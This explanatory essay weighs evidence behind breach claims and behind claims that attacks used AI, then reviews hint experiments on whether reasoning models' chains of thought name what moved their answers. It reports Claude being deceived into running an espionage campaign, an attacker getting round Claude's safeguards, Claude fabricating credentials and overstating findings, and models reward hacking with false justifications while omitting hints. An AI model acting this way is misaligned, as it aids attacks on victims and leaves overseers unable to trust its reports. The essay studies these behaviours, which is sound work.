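On 5 August 2026, Connor Moucka, a Canadian who used the names Judische and Waifu, pleaded guilty to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. The U.S. Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* states that he and others used stolen login credentials to access the data of at least 165 customers. It reports more than $2.5 million in ransoms and more than $9.5 million in losses to the victim companies. The headline describes a hack of the provider, as the extortionists had claimed, but the text describes thefts from the provider's customers.

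A guilty plea is also a self-report, though the incentives are very different from those on a criminal forum. Moucka was admitting to crimes that carry up to 30 years in prison, plus a mandatory minimum of two. Defendants may accept a prosecutor's wording to settle a case, but this wording agrees with what Mandiant found two years earlier. It doesn't completely rule out the Hudson Rock version, because an employee's stolen ServiceNow password is also a stolen login credential. Krebs on Security (2026) says more specifically that the hackers went after stolen credentials for customer accounts that did not enforce MFA.

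It is also unclear whether the person who spoke to Hudson Rock had carried out any of the break-ins. Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Arrested in Snowflake Data Extortions* (2024) reports that Judische appears to have handed some of the selling to others. A seller might know what was in the files but know only second-hand how a partner got them.

### Three other disputed breaches

In January 2026 a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed full access to the systems of Resecurity, an American security company, and posted screenshots as proof. Resecurity replied that the intruders had entered a honeypot, a decoy system built to attract attackers, which it had filled with synthetic data. The decoy held more than 28,000 invented consumer records and 190,000 invented payments.

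Resecurity published a description of the decoy, and of an intruder's activity in it, on 24 December, about ten days before the group announced its success. So although "it was only a decoy" is a convenient thing for an embarrassed security company to say, Resecurity could hardly have made it up in response to the announcement. If its account is right, the intruders did enter a machine and copy its files, and may have sincerely believed that they had robbed Resecurity. Their screenshots proved that they had accessed something, but they could not tell from the inside what it was.

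In 2017, an attacker claimed to have spent a long time inside the network of Mandiant, which FireEye then owned, and posted documents and screenshots from one of its analysts. The attacker probably knew this claim was false. FireEye found that the attacker had taken the analyst's passwords from earlier breaches at other companies and used them to open personal accounts, including LinkedIn and email. Three of the published documents did belong to FireEye, but they came from those accounts. Some of the screenshots implied that the attacker had entered the corporate network, but FireEye found only failed attempts to log in. FireEye, like Snowflake, had a stake in the result of its own investigation, and both companies found that the attacker had used one person's real password to support a claim about the whole company.

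In Oracle's case, by contrast, the evidence supported the intruder's account over the company's. In March 2025 an intruder using the name rose87168 offered six million records for sale, supposedly from the login servers of Oracle Cloud. Oracle answered, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud." But the intruder had put a text file containing their email address on an Oracle login server, and the Internet Archive held a copy of the page. The news site BleepingComputer showed samples of the data to companies named in them, and several confirmed that the details were theirs.

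In April Oracle told customers that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers", which it said were not part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current cloud service. The intruder's main claim was therefore true, because they had got into servers that Oracle ran and taken real customers' login data. Oracle's denial was accurate only if "Oracle Cloud" excluded its older service, which many customers would not have guessed.

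The rest of the intruder's account has less support. Oracle said the intruder had exposed no usable passwords because those on the servers were encrypted or hashed (scrambled in a way that is hard to reverse). The intruder also described them as encrypted but suggested that buyers could unlock them. Nobody outside Oracle has publicly verified the total of six million. The intruder claimed to have used a known flaw, and outside researchers proposed one in Oracle's access-management software, but Oracle did not publicly confirm it.

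### What an extortionist can prove

The file on Oracle's server was good evidence because someone without access could not easily have put it there, and because an independent archive kept a copy. Judische gave another kind of proof, apparently without meaning to. On 2 May 2024 he claimed on a Telegram channel to have hacked Santander, and he repeated the claim on 13 May, the day before the bank disclosed its breach. He also named other Snowflake victims before their data went on sale, which someone who had only read the news could not have done.

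Sample data is similarly easy to check. The affected organisation can compare it with its own records, and customers can say whether their details are right. Even if the data matches, somebody has to rule out an older theft, a decoy or a different source, as FireEye did. The owner of a stolen password can also test whether it works, and so whether someone holding it could have logged in, but only login records can show whether that person did.

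Those same records usually show how a thief got in, but outsiders rarely see them. A stolen Ticketmaster customer record looks the same whether the thief used a password or a forged token, so genuine samples could not have settled the Snowflake dispute. The logs belonged to Snowflake and its customers, who each had an interest in the answer. Mandiant's work mattered so much because it combined evidence from several victims with leaked passwords that criminals had been collecting for years, and neither Snowflake nor the extortionists had produced those leaks to support their own account.

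Claims about scale are harder to check than samples, because confirming that a few hundred records are genuine doesn't establish how many more there are. The speaker claimed 400 victim companies, while investigators and prosecutors counted about 165. They may have missed some victims, but nobody has publicly accounted for the other 235. Sellers can also exaggerate a target's importance. Kiberphant0m, who sold some of Judische's stolen data, advertised "American Telecom Access (100B+ Revenue)" for $200,000. But the data concerned Verizon's push-to-talk service, a walkie-talkie system used mainly by government agencies and emergency workers, and 404 Media reported that the hackers had broken into an outside supplier.

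Kiberphant0m also described one set of stolen data as worth "several million dollars". He was Cameron Wagenius, a US soldier, who received a 70-month prison sentence in September 2026. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026) reports that prosecutors calculated he had made around $1,500 from selling stolen data. His asking prices were plainly a poor guide to what buyers would pay, though his low earnings don't prove the data was worthless, since buyers may have distrusted him or feared arrest.

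An attacker's skill is even harder to judge from the attacker's own account, because getting round a corporate sign-in system and generating tokens for hundreds of companies sounds much more impressive than trying old passwords. Mandiant found that the thieves often came in through Snowflake's ordinary web page or its standard command-line program. It also identified a custom tool that seemed to help them survey a customer's data, which it named Frostbite, but it never recovered a complete copy. It concluded that the campaign was "not the result of any particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique, or procedure". But prosecutors, like extortionists, have reasons to make a hacker sound formidable. When Moucka pleaded guilty, the Justice Department presented the case as proof of its commitment to prosecuting "sophisticated cybercriminals".

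## Attacks attributed to AI: who says so, and on what evidence

When attackers use a commercial AI model, the company that runs it may know more about the attackers' methods than the victims do, because it can log what the attackers typed and what the model did in response. Like Snowflake, the company is also an interested party, since its account affects how people see its product.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a spying campaign against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a program the group built to break each attack into small tasks and pass them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's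 coding agent. According to the report, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days tracing it and banning accounts. It confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It claimed that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself, with people supervising.

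### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic's records of how people use Claude are telemetry, but the company acknowledged that it could see only Claude's part in the operation. The records would not show whether the operators also planned on paper, wrote code by hand or used another company's model.

Anthropic said it based the figure of 80 to 90 per cent on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", but it did not publish a count. At the campaign's peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody types that fast, so software must have been sending them. But the speed doesn't show whether Claude or the framework decided what to do next. According to Anthropic, the framework kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next.

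Anthropic's shorter public summary also got the speed wrong at first, giving a rate of thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later. The mistake was large, since 3,000 requests would take nearly 17 minutes at three a second, but the corrected rate is still too fast for a person.

Anthropic's other argument was that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which the company saw as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to people. This is weak evidence, because a short summary of a large database, written for someone to read, would produce the same imbalance. Anthropic reports that Claude did write summaries for the operators to review.

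The examples in the full report are more helpful. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while people spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and people spent five to twenty minutes. Even if people took as long as possible and Claude as little as possible, the human share of the time comes out the same in both:

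10 ÷ (60 + 10) ≈ 14 per cent

20 ÷ (120 + 20) ≈ 14 per cent

These figures leave out everything people did before the attack began. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and that people had done it. The full report applies the 80 to 90 per cent to tactical work, which excludes this preparation. That claim is much easier to defend than the one in the public summary, which applies the figure to "the campaign".

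Klein also said that Claude would list the systems it had found at a target, then wait for a person to review the list before testing them for weaknesses. He thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, and he called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Anthropic estimates in its summary that people made four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign, which is consistent with Klein's account. Four decisions could take a tiny share of the working time and still determine which organisations the group broke into.

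Klein also said the usage logs showed the group working mostly from nine to six and not at weekends. He offered this as evidence that the group was Chinese, but the hours also suggest that the operators wanted somebody present, perhaps to give those approvals, since a system that needed no supervision could have run all night.

### The missing indicators

Security researchers complained that they could not check any of this. Investigators who report a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the network addresses the attackers used or digital fingerprints of their tools, but Anthropic published none. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organisations can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether they were victims too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn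 that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report contained nothing defenders could act on.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. That helps the recipients protect themselves, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's word.

Publishing the indicators could have confirmed that the break-ins happened but not that Claude did most of the work, so it would have settled less than the complaint implies. A victim could have found a listed network address in its logs and confirmed that the campaign reached its systems. But the attackers mostly used ordinary security-testing tools, and a scan by such a tool leaves much the same trace whether a person or Claude started it.

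Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked to see prompts, code samples and failures, which would have been more relevant evidence. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to intervene, where the model made things up, or which tasks ordinary tools could have done just as well. Anthropic had records of the sessions that could answer many of these questions. It had reason to keep some of them private, since prompts that got past Claude's safeguards could help other attackers do the same.

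Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that the hackers wanted publicity, because she found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. If she is right, the telemetry would still accurately record what the operators typed, but they would have typed it expecting Anthropic to read it. The choice of model is the only public evidence for her suggestion. The operators also disguised their purpose from Claude, which is easier to explain if they hoped to avoid detection.

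Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the attack, because reporting it meant making the embarrassing admission that spies had misused its product. But it was also advertising how capable that product was, and it argued in the same report that the abilities the attackers had exploited made Claude crucial for defence. Anthropic therefore had a reason to choose the more impressive of two defensible descriptions.

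Some of the exaggeration came from other people. CyberScoop's article opens by describing a breach of at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of successes.

### Claude's false reports to the attackers

The attackers also had to decide how far to trust Claude's account of the break-in they were using it to carry out. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" while it worked for them. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery.

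The attackers could easily test some of Claude's claims, for example by trying a password or searching the web to see whether a supposed secret was already public. Other claims would have been harder to check. If Claude reported that it had searched a database and found nothing else of value, the attackers would have had to repeat the search to be sure. Anthropic said that the attackers had to validate all claimed results carefully, and called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This need for checking is also a reason to be cautious about the low estimate of human effort, since some of the checking may have happened where Anthropic couldn't see it.

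The public summary describes these errors more mildly, saying that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and "occasionally" invented credentials. It omits the word "frequently". Murray goes further than Anthropic, writing that Claude "frequently lied" to the attackers by pretending to have finished tasks. Anthropic reported no intent to deceive, and the errors it describes could equally be confabulation. Murray suggests that the errors might explain why the group succeeded against so few targets, but good defences could also explain it.

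False reports of this kind can also mislead investigators. Claude kept notes for the operators, listing the services it had discovered, the credentials it had taken and the progress of each attack. Anyone who reconstructed the campaign from those notes would have repeated Claude's mistakes. Anthropic said it had "validated" the successful intrusions but did not say how. It also contacted affected organisations, which could have checked. Anthropic said its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data. That is a sensible way to get through a huge volume of logs, but somebody has to check Claude's analysis against the logs too.

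### Grading a source and its information

Intelligence analysts have a standard notation for such problems, known as the Admiralty code. Its invention is usually credited to John Godfrey, who directed British naval intelligence around the time of the Second World War, and NATO countries still use it. An analyst gives each piece of information a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses this version:

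| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: Reliable | 1: Confirmed |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtfully true |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability unknown | 6: Difficult to say |

The analyst chooses the letter for the source and the number for the claim separately, so a doubtful claim from a reliable source gets A4. An F or a 6 means that the analyst has too little information to judge, so neither is the worst grade. A claim needs confirmation from other independent sources to get a 1, but it can get a 2 if it makes sense and fits what else the analyst knows.

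Unit 42 built the code into a framework for attributing attacks to particular groups. Wilhoit and Falcone presented the framework in *From clusters to actors* at a conference in September 2025. It gives common kinds of evidence a starting grade. Telemetry starts at A for reliability, and analysts lower that grade if they find signs of tampering with the logging. An IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, starts at 4 for credibility, because one address can host many unrelated services and may soon pass to somebody else. Analysts can raise that grade if, for example, they find the address written into the attackers' malware during a live incident and see the malware communicating. Information graded A2 counts for much more than information graded C3.

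Unit 42's analysts record why they changed the starting grade for a piece of evidence, and a review board examines the evidence before the company reclassifies a cluster of activity as a group. Starting grades make different analysts' work more consistent, but someone still has to judge what grade a particular log deserves. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* also scores individual pieces of evidence, and combines those scores with tests of alternative explanations.

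Unit 42 designed its framework to establish who was responsible for an attack, but its grades also work for claims about method. Anthropic's investigators had telemetry, which would start at A. Outsiders have only Anthropic's description of it, for which B seems fair because the company has direct access to the evidence but also a commercial interest in the result. The claim that the group used Claude in real break-ins would then rate B2, because it is plausible and fits other reports of misuse, but no independent source has publicly confirmed it. The claim that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work would rate B3 at best, because the figure depends heavily on what counts as work.

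The operators could have graded Claude in the same way. A source that frequently overstates its findings but is sometimes right gets a D. A password from that source might start at D3, and if it opened the account, the grade would become D1. The letter would stay at D because one working password doesn't make the next one more trustworthy.

### A database of 289 incidents

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter about security and AI, built a public database to find out how much attackers use AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks since 2023 and grades the evidence that AI played a part. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 incidents.

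| Grade | Incidents | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, with evidence such as provider telemetry or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from artefacts, such as code that a model appears to have written |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from one secondary source or based on the attacker's own claim |

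An attacker's unsupported claim to have used AI therefore gets the lowest grade, however detailed it is. That is a reasonable rule for a database, since someone who wants attention might make the claim even if it were false.

"Confirmed" has a different meaning here from the one it has in the Admiralty code. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers. Even if all 57 were among the confirmed cases, that would leave:

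146 − 57 = 89

At least 89 of the 146 confirmed incidents, about 61 per cent, lack a second independent publisher. Many of these reports may still be true, because a provider reading its own logs is a good source. But an analyst using the Admiralty code would normally rate them 2 rather than 1.

The grades also concern whether attackers used AI, and give little indication of how much it did. The campaign Anthropic reported meets the conditions for "confirmed", since Anthropic was the provider and had telemetry, but that grade would not confirm that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The database records AI's role separately, with AI running the attack on its own in 25 incidents, working semi-autonomously in 67 and assisting a person in 197. AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 27 incidents from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026.

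AI models improved greatly over those years, so much of that rise is probably real. But the database counts published reports, and security firms and providers have also been looking harder. Attacks that use a model running on the attacker's own computer leave no provider telemetry, so they are less likely to get the top grade, or to enter the database at all. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, acknowledges that the collection has "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong".

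### Grading three Japanese cases

Three cases involving Japanese teenagers show how much a grade depends on the exact claim. In January 2025 someone broke into the app server of Kaikatsu Club, an internet cafe chain, and took about 7.25 million membership records. Tokyo police served an arrest warrant on a 17-year-old from Osaka that December. The database lists the AI use as suspected.

Kyodo's *17-yr-old suspected of carrying out cyberattack with AI help in Japan* (2025) relies on one unnamed "investigative source", who said a conversational AI had generated the boy's program. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) attributes the claim to the Metropolitan Police Department and names ChatGPT. Both reports probably come from the same investigation, which would make them one source. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1295* (2025) adds no new source.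 It cites the Kyodo article and a notice the cafe company published in March, nine months before the arrest.

The analyst then has to ask what the police based the claim on. Neither news agency mentions chat records from the boy's devices or from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. But the police believed he had got the chatbot's help by avoiding direct references to cyberattacks. They could hardly have known that unless they had read his prompts or he had described them, so they may well have had better evidence than the articles mention. The boy also admitted the charges of unauthorised computer access and obstruction of business, but that doesn't necessarily mean he admitted that ChatGPT wrote the program.

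The boy might also have written the program himself. He had been learning to code since elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. He also wanted attention, as he announced the attack in advance and reported its success live on social media. But neither agency reports that he boasted about using AI.

Under the Admiralty code, the claim would rate about B2, since the police are usually reliable and the story makes sense. The database's lowest grade, "suspected", looks harsh by comparison, especially as governments can be sources for its top grade, but the top grade also requires evidence such as recovered prompts, and neither agency describes any. If the police published the boy's chats, the case could move from the lowest grade to the highest.

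In July 2026 the police arrested an alleged accomplice, who had been 16 at the time of the attack. The Tokyo Reporter's headline, *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026), links the chatbot to this second teenager, though both may have used it. Either way, the arrest adds little corroboration, because the information still comes from the same police force.

The database also lists as suspected a case from February 2025, when Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 for allegedly using other people's logins to take out at least 2,500 phone subscriptions with Rakuten Mobile and then selling them. The claim about AI is itself unclear, because news reports describe ChatGPT's role differently. According to police sources quoted by The Japan Times (2025), the boys' program "used ChatGPT", which could mean that it consulted the chatbot while running. The Standard's *Japanese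 teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts* says the boys developed the program with ChatGPT. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* describes a home-made program that the chatbot made more efficient.

Those are three different methods, and evidence for one would not prove the others. The Standard also attributes the ChatGPT detail to the Yomiuri Shimbun and other media, while a police spokesman confirmed arrests. One of the boys reportedly wanted to attract attention by carrying out a sophisticated scheme, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the technology's role. A C3 rating seems about right for the AI claim. The evidence for the stolen logins is much stronger, because police found about 3.3 billion sets of IDs and passwords on the boys' computers.

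In the third case, a boy described a smaller role for AI than the news coverage did. In July 2026 police arrested a 15-year-old over the cancellation of 46,812 accounts at Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that he used ChatGPT to create a malicious program. But Hiru News quotes him as saying that he wrote the cancellation code himself, found it slow, then asked ChatGPT and finished it in a different programming language.

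He may have wanted credit for his own skill, but he was also telling the police that he had personally written the code for a crime, a claim that would not obviously help him. If his account is right, ChatGPT helped speed up an attack that he already knew how to carry out. The phrase "used ChatGPT to create a program" fits that account, but it would also fit a boy who couldn't program at all. Dated copies of both versions of the code, and the chat itself, would help show which description is more accurate.

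### Reading the attackers' sessions

In a few cases, outside investigators have obtained that kind of record. Oasis Security studied a campaign against Mexican government bodies in which a single attacker collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. Its researchers examined data from the attacker's infrastructure, including logs of conversations with Claude. They found that the attacker had tried to get round Claude's safeguards, revised prompts repeatedly, and used Claude at several stages of the attack.

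A session log is better evidence of method than a police summary or an attacker's boast, because it can show what the person asked for, what the model refused, and how often the person had to correct it or try again. Easterly wanted these details from Anthropic. The researchers did not work for Anthropic, so they had less reason to make Claude look powerful or harmless.

Even a complete log needs checking against other evidence, because Claude's statements in it may be as unreliable as those it made to its operators in the November 2025 campaign. Oasis Security also had traces of the stolen data and other artefacts from the operation.

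Software found on an attacker's machine is less informative without records of the sessions. Miessler keeps a second database of 154 freely available programs that let AI models carry out hacking tasks, and published reports link 14 of them to real attacks. Finding one of these programs shows that an attacker had it and perhaps ran it, but not how much of the attack the model handled or whether its attempts worked.

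AI providers can compare attackers with one another because they see far more sessions than someone who recovers a single attacker's files. Anthropic, for example, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and summarised the activity on each. But these were only the accounts that its safeguards or investigators had caught, so the most careful attackers may be missing.

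A provider's records could also help to check recovered logs. In the Mexican case, the attacker could have altered the logs before they were recovered. If Anthropic still holds its own record of those sessions, comparing the two would show whether the logs had been changed.

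## Hint experiments: does a model's written reasoning name what moved its answer?

A complete and unaltered log of a model's session shows what the model wrote before it acted, but that text may leave out the real reason it acted. Researchers can test for this by supplying the reason themselves. They plant a hint in a question, confirm that the model's answer changed to match the hint, and then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

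### How the experiment works

The experimenter asks the model each question twice. One of Anthropic's examples is a question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer: red meat, dietary fat, fish or obesity. Suppose the model answers obesity. The experimenter then asks again from scratch, adding a line of fake metadata that gives the answer as fish.

If the model still answers obesity, or switches to red meat, the experimenter sets the case aside because nothing suggests that the hint worked. If it switches to fish, the hint probably changed the answer, and the experimenter checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. "The metadata lists fish, so I'll go with that" would count as a mention, but a long argument about the dangers of fish would not count if it never mentioned the metadata.

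The faithfulness rate is the share of moved answers whose reasoning mentions the hint:

faithfulness rate = moved answers with a mention ÷ all moved answers

If a hint moves 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25 per cent. The rate excludes the other 60 answers.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. As the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, and found that the feature could change the answer without being mentioned in any of the reasoning.

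Hints that point to correct answers weaken the design, because a model may get a question right on its second try without help. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) measured how often this happens. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a correct hint, the model would have appeared to use it without mentioning it in all 16 cases.

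Many experimenters therefore use only wrong hints. *CRoS* (2026) also keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and asks for open-ended answers instead of offering four options. A model that switches from a correct answer to the exact wrong one in the hint is very unlikely to have reached that answer by guessing.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of the experiment, published in 2025 as *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

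The experiments used six kinds of hint. One was an expert's opinion ("a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]"), and another was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. The others were a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, code from the program that would mark the test, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer.

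Averaged over all hints, Claude mentioned the ones it had used 25 per cent of the time and R1 39 per cent. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41 per cent and R1's was 19 per cent. Anthropic rules out brevity as the reason for the omissions, because reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Both models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions, where readers are least able to judge the answer themselves.

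Chen and colleagues then tried to raise the rate by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems that required it to use its reasoning more. The rate rose at first, by 63 per cent in relative terms on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another. It then levelled off at 28 per cent on the first set and 20 per cent on the second.

Another of their experiments studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The researchers planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. It often built a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

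*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar pattern in arithmetic. In its training problems, 75 per cent of the hints were correct, so a model could get about that score just by copying them. As ordinary training went on, the model followed wrong hints much more often, but its reasoning still rarely mentioned them. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not favour reasoning that mentions the hint. The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers the related explanation that sentences in a chain of thought usually help the model reach its answer, and mentioning a hint may not.

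If that is right, a model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning may not be concealing it. The same essay argues that hints often influence the reasoning as the model writes it, so the text does more than justify an answer already chosen. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) supports this with a causal analysis, which found that hints the reasoning never mentioned still affected the answer through the reasoning. It also found that models mentioned hints far more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings, when the researchers allowed more computation for each question. These are good arguments against calling the written reasoning a sham, but they are less help to somebody who wants to know what moved the answer, because an unmentioned hint is still missing from the text.

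### Twelve more models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 might have been unusual. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the experiment on 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models from nine developers. Young asked every model 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six different hints. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, excluding the visual hints, which rarely worked.

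Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. For example, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

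| Hint | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 69.9% |
| The marking system's expected answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models mentioned hints that suggested cheating, such as a stolen answer key, much more often than they mentioned social pressure, such as an expert's opinion or the model's own earlier answer. This is reassuring for anyone looking for rule-breaking, but social pressure is far more common in conversations.

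R1 scored 74.8 per cent for acknowledging hints in Young's test, nearly twice the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the company serving R1 may have updated it, and the two studies may have judged acknowledgement by different standards.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would read. A simple keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. That may be too strong, because an answer to a multiple-choice question can be short and leave out most of the reasoning behind it.

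### What counts as a mention

When a study has thousands of cases, a program or another AI model usually decides whether each passage acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three such classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. A program that searched for telltale phrases classified 74.4 per cent as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of three AI models to judge the cases the program missed raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, gave 69.7 per cent, which Young used as the main result in the other study.

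The choice of classifier also changed which models ranked highest. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12, at 98.9 per cent, with the phrase search and the panel combined, but seventh, at 68.3 per cent, with Claude as the classifier. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moved from ninth to third.

The gap was widest for expert opinions, where the combined method found an acknowledgement in 97.3 per cent of cases and Claude found one in 53.9 per cent. In 883 cases the combined method counted the reasoning as faithful and Claude did not, while the reverse happened only twice.

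The two methods measured different things. Suppose the reasoning reads "The professor thinks it's B. Let me work through the options", and then argues its way to B. A phrase search would count that as a mention of the hint. Young had asked Claude to judge something stricter, whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and Claude might well decide that the argument for B stands on its own. But the model had given a different answer without the hint, so the hint probably moved its answer, even though the reasoning presents B as the result of independent work.

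An investigator should therefore check which standard a published rate is based on. A phrase search is enough to show whether the reasoning left the hint out, but it overstates how often the model described the hint's influence accurately.

### Newer commercial models

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025. GPT-5.2 mentioned the hint in 2.0 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5 per cent. These figures can't be compared directly with Chen's, because Mehta divided by all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint. If a hint didn't affect the answer, a model that doesn't mention it hasn't left out an influence on that answer. GPT-5.2's 2.0 per cent could therefore mean that it used hints without saying so, ignored them, or did some of each.

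Mehta also tried two ways of getting models to mention hints. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to check the question for hints and report any they found raised the rate to 100 per cent, but models given this instruction also appeared to report hints in 68.2 per cent of questions that contained none. On those figures the likelihood ratio of a reported hint is small:

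1 ÷ 0.682 ≈ 1.5

If a hint is as likely to be present as absent, such a report raises the probability that one is present from 50 to only about 59 per cent. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because Mehta's detector searched for words such as "hint", "metadata" and "notice", and so could have counted "I notice no hints" as a report of a hint.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) avoided the problem with the denominator by measuring unmentioned hint use directly. Dhoot took questions that each model could usually answer, counted how often it chose the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when given no hint. With simple hints, the difference across the 11 models tested ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models to 38 points for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was only moderately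 likely to follow a hint, but it was the most likely of the 11 to leave that out of its reasoning.

Developers' own documents can be more general. Anthropic, for example, calls the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Such reasoning helps predict what the model will do next, but it can still omit one of the causes of that action.

### How much silence proves

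Suppose an investigator finds that a prompt contained a hint and that the model gave the hinted answer. The investigator thinks the model is equally likely to have used the hint or reached the answer without it, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The model's written reasoning does not mention the hint.

If the model mentions 25 per cent of the hints it uses, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, it is silent about the other 75 per cent. Assume also that a model that did not use the hint never mentions it, so that in such cases it is silent 100 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of silence is then:

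0.75 ÷ 1 = 0.75

The odds that the model used the hint fall from 1 to 1 to 0.75 to 1, and the probability becomes:

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 1) ≈ 43 per cent

Silence has lowered the probability only from 50 to about 43 per cent.

The assumption is not quite true, since a model may mention a hint in order to reject it. If that happened in 10 per cent of the cases in which the model did not use the hint, the ratio would be 0.75 ÷ 0.9, and silence would lower the probability that the model used the hint only to about 45 per cent. A mention would raise that probability to about 71 per cent, whereas under the original assumption any mention would prove that the model used the hint.

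The result depends heavily on the mention rate. These figures keep the even prior odds and the original assumption:

| Model and test | Mention rate | Probability of use after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to exploit hints, 2025 | 2% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 25% | 43% |
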